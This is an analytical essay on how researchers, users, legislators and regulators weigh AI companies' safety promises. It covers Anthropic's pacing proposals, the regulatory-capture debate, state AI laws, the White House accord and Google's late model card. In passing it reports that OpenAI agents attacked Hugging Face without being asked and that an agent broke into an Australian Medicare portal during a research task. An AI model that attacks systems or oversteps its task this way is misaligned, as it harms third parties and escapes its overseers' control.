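Anthropic's employees posted photographs of thank-you messages that supporters had chalked on the pavement outside their San Francisco office. Amodei nevertheless had to apologise for an internal note in which he attacked OpenAI and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not offering Trump "dictator-like praise". Outside OpenAI's office, people had chalked appeals to stand up for civil liberties. Altman called an all-staff meeting for Tuesday 3 March to discuss what to do next.

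The meeting suggests that OpenAI's leaders thought their staff needed an explanation. It does not suggest that the staff had come to trust Anthropic more, since an employee could object to the speed, terms or customer of OpenAI's deal without having an opinion of a competitor's safeguards.

### Whether one audience's judgement reached another

Users could have read that Anthropic had dropped its pledge. The Wall Street Journal covered the news, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* brought it to readers who mostly don't follow research on AI risk. Any effect of researchers' disappointment on users was too small to prevent a record week for sign-ups.

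A likely reason is that the two decisions were rarely reported together. The reports on the Pentagon dispute by O'Brien and Toropin, Quiroz-Gutierrez, Gold, Axios and The Philadelphia Inquirer don't mention that Anthropic had just abandoned its best-known safety pledge. Neither does Duffy, who calls Anthropic arguably the most safety-conscious of America's leading AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the dispute bolstered the company's reputation as a safety-minded developer, in the same week that some safety researchers were reconsidering it. A reader of these articles would have found no researchers' judgment in them to defer to.

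Users may instead have heard about both decisions and cared more about the second. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are easier to picture than a threshold for automated AI research, and people could see the government punish the company for its refusal. Nobody asked new users what they knew, so the figures can't show whether they were unaware of the broken pledge or indifferent to it.

The executive branch's hostility may have affected users more than the researchers' disappointment did. Suppose a user who distrusts the administration thinks there is a 70% chance it would attack a company that would protect her, and a 30% chance it would attack one that wouldn't. The attack raises her trust in the company from 50% to 70%. A supporter of the administration who also starts at 50% but reverses those probabilities ends up at 30%. This would be real transfer, in opposite directions for the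 two users, but only the first user's response would appear in the download figures. However, Amodei's refusal, the punishment and OpenAI's deal all came within about two days, so their timing can't be used to separate users' reaction to the attack from their admiration for the refusal.

People rarely gave another audience's trust in Anthropic as a reason for their own. Lockheed Martin cited an order, and the senators and former officials cited the purpose of a law. Users who explained themselves online cited OpenAI's conduct and its president's donation. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, had herself argued for keeping generative AI out of weapons. She was still unimpressed by Amodei's stand because she blamed his company for years of exaggerated claims about what the technology could do. The clearest exceptions were the forum writers who said they had once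 relied on the word of Anthropic's staff. Unlike the other audiences, they knew those employees personally or at least argued with them regularly.

Mowshowitz is one of the few people who publicly weighed both decisions. He gave Anthropic credit for standing up to the Pentagon but still lowered his trust in its promises. He sees more hope in a developer that takes a particular stand now than in one that promises to take a stand later. The two opinions are compatible because they concern different things, so a user who admired the refusal would have needed further evidence before relying on the company to pause.

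## Developers that ask for regulation or a slowdown

Anthropic publicly lost a contract when it refused the Pentagon's terms. It is harder to tell what a developer gives up when it asks the government to regulate its whole industry, and some people conclude that the developer gains. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, two audiences drew opposite conclusions from such a request, and people have reacted to Anthropic's requests in much the same way.

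### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

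To accuse a developer of seeking regulation for its own benefit, a critic has to identify a rule, a rival that the rule would burden and a gain to the developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* does this by arguing that strict rules would impose costs that only rich, established developers could meet, so new companies would fail and Anthropic would face less competition. It adds that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models.

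Suppose complying with a rule costs any developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.02 percent of the $110 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic was expecting by the end of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. The same amount is 4 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and twice the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

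Anthropic replies that the start-up would pay nothing. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes thresholds in the federal framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

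These exemptions are a better reply to Sacks than to The American Conservative. Anthropic's framework would still apply to a new company that spends $1 billion on research before it has any customers, and very few other newcomers could threaten Anthropic. The framework could therefore burden the few start-ups that might become serious rivals, even if it spares nearly all the others.

The table applies the same test to Anthropic's main proposals.

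| Proposal | Whom it could burden | Possible gain to Anthropic | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing, with a power to block releases | Developers just above the thresholds; open developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it | Fewer challengers | Its own models could be blocked |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Companies with more to hide or less money | A reputation for openness | Outsiders see its failures |
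| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next | Whichever company is ahead | Protection if a rival gets ahead | High while it leads |
| Limits on pace agreed among companies | Companies trying to catch up | It keeps its position | Slower growth |
| Chip export controls and action against distillation | Chinese developers | Fewer cheap competitors | Little |

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic's concern and its interest coincide most closely in the last row, yet American critics have focused on the burden on American start-ups. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also didn't sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the company published its own statement three days later, saying it had never advocated a ban on such models but wanted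 a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

### The company's answer to Sacks

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, in which he aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

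Hoffman is a prominent donor to Democrats, so his support probably did little for Anthropic with Republicans and may have confirmed their suspicions. Amodei's appeal to Vance's views was better aimed at Republicans, but Vance hadn't endorsed Anthropic.

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, quotes Sacks as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic had exaggerated them. In August 2026 he called Amodei's plan for federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win. Those delays would hold up Anthropic's models too, so he also needs to show that they would hurt its rivals more. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, so his own audience could reasonably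 ask what he gained from fewer rules.

In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng, who teaches AI and invests in it, argues that leading companies exaggerate the danger of their technology to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. He also warns against using fear to lobby for laws that would hold back competing products such as open source. He thinks this has damaged public trust in the whole field. If he is right, an appeal that persuades legislators can reduce public trust in every developer, including those that made no such appeal.

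Ng cites an Edelman survey in which 49 percent of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17 percent embraced it. The survey doesn't show why people distrust AI. Ng himself mentions that people take "higher productivity" to mean layoffs, which would make them wary of AI even if no executive had ever mentioned catastrophe.

### What the companies did about actual bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to remove the state's power to sue over unsafe practices before any harm occurred. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

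A simple theory of regulatory capture, in which developers seek rules to keep out newcomers, fits this history badly. OpenAI was the best-known developer in 2024 and had as much to gain as anyone from keeping out newcomers, yet it opposed the bill. Anthropic would probably not have weakened a rule that it wanted to use against competitors. But a company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much might have acted as Anthropic did.

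The companies differed again over SB 53 in 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers satisfy the state by complying with federal or European rules. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. This went further than its earlier requests but was consistent with them, since a national law that replaced the states' laws would give it the single standard it had long wanted.

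Political spending shows which rules donors want, but not why they want them. Some users who left ChatGPT cited a $25 million pro-Trump donation by OpenAI's Brockman. He was also an early backer of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's donations were personal, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI than Anthropic's gift is about Anthropic. Admirers can see Anthropic's gift as proof that the company means what it says, while critics can see it as an attempt to buy a favourable law.

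### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison later counted 1,324. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives, and Amodei was one of them.

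Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employers, so the letter is poor evidence that staff would speak up if their employer broke a promise. Staff see more than any other audience, but a legislator shouldn't count their support for the letter and the companies' support as two independent opinions.

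An earlier letter is better evidence of that. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former employees said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They criticised their own companies and asked for protection from retaliation.

The 2026 letter impressed at least one independent reader. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz calls it the most important open letter in years, partly because he hadn't known such a letter could get so much support. Employees who had privately worried about the pace of development could also see how many colleagues agreed.

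### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

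He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. In a reply quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That might reassure an investor, or an official worried about China. A reader who already suspects Anthropic would take it as a sign that the company expects to lose little under the plan, since the leaders stay ahead if every company slows down equally.

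Even praise from rivals who rarely agree, such as Altman and Amodei, won't reassure anyone who holds the capture theory, because the theory predicts that all the large incumbents will welcome rules that keep others out. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Much better evidence would be support from a start-up or an open-source developer, which such rules would hurt if the theory is right.

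The executives also agreed to less than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

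Antitrust law would also be an obstacle to a formal agreement among rivals. It restricts deals between competitors because they can use them to divide up a market, which is The American Conservative's complaint. Felstead (2026) asks in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* whether the law might prevent a coordinated pause, and Amodei wanted the government to grant a waiver.

Independent critics often agreed that AI was moving too fast but did not think Amodei should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. In his summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that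 bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, an opinion article, also welcomes the appeal but suspects that Amodei wanted to pre-empt government regulation as pressure for it grew. This is almost the opposite of Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants the government to regulate AI, since The Tribune suspects that it wants the industry to do so instead. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) accepts that AI poses real risks but recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model over dangers that now look small.

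The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. According to Alberto, China's state-run *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to curb the country's AI development.

| Respondent | Is AI moving too fast? | Is Amodei's motive good? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Hassabis | Yes | Did not question it |
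| Musk | Yes, but research is unlikely to slow | Did not question it |
| Karpf | Yes | Perhaps, but nobody should rely on it |
| The Tribune | Yes | Doubtful |
| The American Conservative | Left open | Perhaps in part, but Anthropic would profit |
| The Blaze | Not shown | Doubtful |
| Trump | No | Doubtful |
| *Global Times* | Left open | No |

Mehta and Winship's theory predicts that people stop listening to someone they think is self-interested. But Karpf and The Tribune accepted Amodei's warning and used his interest to argue against his remedy, which they thought would leave too much to the industry. Trump's reaction fits Wood's prediction that people who don't believe a warning will look for a hidden motive. These respondents all chose to comment in public, so the table can't show how common each view is.

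### A warning before a share sale

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. Altman said the same day that OpenAI no longer planned to list in 2026 because, with so much happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* calls this a dig at Anthropic and notes that OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year. Altman could therefore cite safety as the reason for a delay that OpenAI probably needed anyway.

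Anthropic's plans to go public barely changed. Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the listing was still likely that year. It slipped from October to November, but Asianet Newsable cites a *Wall Street Journal* source who said the company had chosen the date before the debate over safety. The company's advisers wanted time to present third-quarter results, so the delay was not evidence of caution.

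Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion, and another $26 billion privately. Critics immediately cited the sale, which gave them a large figure to quote. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan blog post, uses it to argue that Amodei wants rules enforced by institutions close to Anthropic. But critics were making this argument before the listing. Sacks had made the charge of regulatory capture more than a year earlier, and Karpf had cited the planned sale in September.

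It is also unclear whether the warning served the company's interest. A chief executive who says that his industry could cause catastrophic damage might frighten investors, which would hurt the company. He might also convince them that the technology is enormously powerful, which is Ng's explanation for such talk. Reports before the sale mentioned a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Hot Air gives the result as about $1.5 trillion. Many things affect a share price, so the difference doesn't show that the warning cost Anthropic half a trillion dollars.

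The listing gives Anthropic's leaders more reason to avoid delays. Each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the price by 1 percent would cost each of them at least $200 million on paper. The company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could act together against the trust that appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors. Dissolving the trust would require the consent of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the people with authority to pause a release would still have it after the company missed a revenue target.

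Staff testimony is therefore less useful than it was. An Anthropic researcher who vouches for the company's safeguards may know more about them than any outsider, but outsiders now have a figure for what her colleagues stand to lose if she says the safeguards don't work.

### Six weeks of delay

Amodei offered stronger evidence of sincerity on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also wrote that the company had now postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend).

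According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work such as safety and was moving more than 100 others. It would also bar any newly trained frontier model for 14 days from research meant to make later models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

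If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October and showed no sign of waiting. By the reasoning that commitments are more credible when they require a sacrifice, the delay should persuade people more than the September essay did, because Anthropic was slowing down alone. But outsiders can't easily check whether the model would otherwise have been ready for training in November. Amodei also announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company already had investors' money. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

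In the essay, Amodei also asked for laws that would bind only frontier companies and let the authorities block training as well as releases. He wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he argued that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. He was giving up a protection the industry might have wanted. California's SB 813, as first proposed, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they passed an outside certification.

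These proposals largely answer The Tribune, since a company trying to avoid regulation wouldn't ask for so much of it. But they also gave people who feared regulatory capture new grounds for suspicion. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let incumbents keep new competitors out of the market. When two audiences suspect opposite motives, a company that reassures one may alarm the other.

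In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's warning and agrees with him about state laws and lawsuits, but mainly doubts that the measures have any force. He thinks companies could game the risk reports, and he says that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access they promised. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Voters who know that should treat Accenture's approval as they would approval from any endorser that depends on the company it endorses.

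Investors instead took Amodei's essay on the need for caution as evidence that Claude was very good. He had mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helped to build, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

### People who gave something up

A person who resigns to give a warning loses a salary and perhaps a fortune, unlike a chief executive who gives the same warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares he valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares. His refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the shares when he made the decision.

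Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's September essay and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

Suppose a voter thinks that a researcher who truly fears a catastrophe would resign in this way with probability 0.1, and one who doesn't would do so with probability 0.005. A resignation raises her belief that the researcher's fear is sincere from 0.5 to 0.95. If she thinks that leaving brings fame and political influence, as The Blaze argues, she might raise the second probability to 0.05, and her belief would rise only to 0.67. Under the original probabilities, learning that another researcher has stayed lowers her belief that he is afraid only from 0.5 to 0.47, because most people who are afraid would stay too. The thousands of employees who haven't resigned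 are therefore weak evidence that nobody inside is worried.

A sincere researcher can still be wrong, and The Blaze reasonably asks which decisions endangered people and what evidence shows it. It also observes that the public finds Coxon's warning credible because of where he used to work. Trust carries over oddly here, since the companies' reputation for ability leads people to believe someone who says the companies can't be trusted.

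Coxon seems to have reached people the companies had not. Alberto writes that worries about safety went mainstream after Coxon's resignation, and Asianet Newsable says former staff sparked the public debate. He was due to appear at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the right, but withdrew. Amodei seems unlikely to have been part of such an event. But Coxon resigned within weeks of the reports on the Hugging Face attack and days before Amodei's essay, so it is impossible to tell how much of the attention was due to him. Trump dismissed the danger a few days later, unpersuaded by Coxon or the company executives.

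## How regulators and legislators treat developers' commitments

An official who takes an AI company at its word risks her own reputation, because people will also blame her if the company breaks its word. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has studied this concern at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. In *Reputation and Power* (2007), he argues that the FDA's power comes largely from its reputation, which inspires both praise and fear.

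### A regulator's own audiences

Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA official's review of Carpenter's book, reports that at the FDA's height the public admired the agency, Congress respected it, drug companies feared it and scientists broadly accepted it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* lists what Carpenter thinks such audiences judge: whether the agency gets decisions right, has the expertise to do so, follows proper procedures and behaves morally.

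One episode suggests that admiration can pass from the public to legislators. In 1962, a bill to strengthen the FDA was failing in Congress when a Senate subcommittee leaked to *The Washington Post* that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries. The newspaper's story made her a heroine in July, and Congress passed the bill by October. Legislators were also reacting to the birth defects, so it is unclear how much the public's admiration for Kelsey influenced them.

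*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) presents a mathematical model of a regulator that guards its reputation. The regulator tests a product and can approve it now or wait for more results. Waiting annoys the people who want the product, but approving a dangerous product does lasting damage to the regulator's reputation, since a later recall only confirms the mistake. The regulator therefore keeps waiting after the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, until more information is no longer worth the delay.

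In the model, the harm seen after testing for a time *t* is *μt* + *σz*(*t*), where *μ* is the product's true danger and the second term is random noise. The regulator's remaining uncertainty about *μ* is

1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²),

where *s* is its uncertainty before testing. This starting uncertainty includes doubt about the company as well as the product, and the doubt about the company shrinks as it submits more products. A regulator therefore needs less testing to become equally sure about a familiar company's product.

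In an invented example, approving a product is worth 10 to the regulator, minus the product's danger. An unknown company's product has an expected danger of 8, but its true danger is equally likely to be 2 or 14. A familiar company with a worse record has a product with an expected danger of 9 and a true danger of either 8.5 or 9.5. One more study would reveal either product's true danger, but complaints about the delay would subtract 0.5 from the value to the regulator.

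Approving the unknown company's product immediately yields 2 on average, but waiting yields 3.5, because the regulator can refuse the product if its danger turns out to be 14. Approving the familiar company's product immediately yields 1, and waiting yields 0.5. So the regulator approves the familiar company's product immediately and makes the unknown company wait, even though the unknown company's product looks safer.

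Carpenter proves more generally that companies that submit more products can expect faster approval and that, up to a point, this is true even of companies with a below-average reputation for safety. He cites studies in which the FDA decided faster on applications from companies that had submitted more of them. In his model, such patterns appear even when large companies have not captured the regulator, though critics often take them as proof of capture.

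If the model applies to AI, officials will act more readily on promises from companies they deal with often, whatever researchers or users think of those companies. That trust would come from the officials' own experience, so it wouldn't have carried over from another audience. Researchers' opinions would matter most for a company that officials hardly know.

A rival theory predicts that concern for reputation makes officials too lenient. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes a model by the economist Clare Leaver in which officials want to look competent. A company will complain about a harsh decision and expose any mistake in it, but has no reason to complain about a generous one. Officials therefore lean towards generosity, and the more their careers depend on their reputation, the more they do so. Which theory fits AI depends on who is likely to expose a mistake. Patients'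 deaths can reveal that officials were too lenient about a drug, but leniency about AI may go undetected because an AI agent can break into a computer system without anyone noticing.

### What the laws leave to the company

Other laws resemble SB 53 in letting companies write most of their own frameworks.

| Instrument | Left to the company | Made public | Checked by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
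| EU code of practice | Its framework and the risks it will accept | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the European Commission can also test models |
| California's SB 53 | The content of its framework | The framework and a report on each new model | No required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | The content of its framework | The framework | A state office, but no required audit |
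| Illinois' SB 315 | The content of its framework | The framework | An annual independent audit |
| White House accord | Its controls and its choice of auditor | Nothing required | The auditor it hires |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

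The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to give the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, and to report serious incidents. It must also normally have outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

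For companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Commission mainly checks whether they keep to the code, and it may count their adherence in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. Even an unpopular company can get the benefits of signing, because they depend on agreeing to scrutiny. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

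California's SB 53 relies more on trust in developers. When a large developer releases a new model, it must report how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but it can comply by reporting that none did. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about how well it follows its safety framework. The state could enforce this rule against a company that lies, but it would first have to learn of the lie, perhaps from an employee. These duties apply to a company based on its revenue and the computing power it uses, regardless of its record.

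Under New York's RAISE Act, a company's record counts against it, because the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The act also gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Illinois' annual audit is a bigger change, because an outsider must check whether the company did what it said. How much officials should rely on the result depends on the auditor, and two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with that problem. SB 813, as first proposed, would have had the Attorney General license private bodies whose certification gave developers some protection from lawsuits. The law itself would then have given a certifier's approval weight in court. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency,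 which would publish information about them and accept complaints about misconduct. Officials could then learn whether an auditor deserves its reputation.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

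Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers requires the company to tell the public what the auditor found. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that companies should develop technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". To judge whether companies do so, customers and the public will have to rely mostly on what the companies choose to tell them.

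Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", giving them credit for a promise on the day they made it, before they could have kept it. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

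The companies that signed the accord took more than two months to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for an independent board committee to meet by the same date to review compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor should apply.

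The administration seems to have chosen the signatories for their importance to the industry, so their selection is poor evidence that it rewards a reputation for safety. Anthropic signed in the same year that the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed less than three months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The administration was also investigating some AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry into potentially unfair or deceptive practices and was expected to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. If it treated broken safety promises the same way, a company that ignored the accord could face legal consequences even though the accord has no formal enforcement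 mechanism. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competition, so he apparently doesn't assume that a company that warns about danger has good motives.

### Google's late safety report

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The complaint concerned events that began on 25 March, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports its safety tests. TechCrunch reported on 3 April that Google was releasing models faster than it published safety reports, and Fortune reported on 9 April that the omission seemed to break the company's promises. Google published a short model card on 16 April, which several AI policy researchers called inadequate, and a fuller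 report at the end of the month.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, took up the complaint next, protesting outside Google DeepMind's London office in June and then organising the parliamentarians' letter. Journalists had raised the complaint first, and researchers had given it expert support before PauseAI took it to Parliament.

The campaigners mainly influenced which facts the parliamentarians noticed. The parliamentarians didn't have to adopt anyone else's distrust of Google, because they could compare the date of the release with the date of the report themselves. PauseAI objects to Google's whole approach to AI, so a sensible legislator would discount its general opinion of the company, but she could still check the dates.

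It was harder to judge whether those dates broke a promise. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agree to be open about how they carry them out, but have no deadline for reporting on a new model. Google said that it was keeping its commitments, and it had described the March version as experimental. The parliamentarians asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outsiders who had tested each model. Those terms would make it clearer whether Google had broken a promise.

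The letter had no legal force, and it did not stop the government from working with Google. In December 2025 the UK government announced a broader partnership with Google DeepMind that included safety research with the UK's AI Security Institute. Ministers may have trusted the company more than the signatories did, or may simply have wanted its technology and expertise.

### The Medicare hearing

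Australian officials learned of a much more serious failure from the company responsible. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

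OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The breach still dominated headlines, and a parliamentary committee questioned the company in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and said the company had work to do "to rebuild trust with the Australian people". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

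Kwon faced questions about the delay and why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his reply that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Press accounts of the hearing focus on this delay and on what OpenAI would do differently, rather than on whether it had kept its earlier safety commitments.

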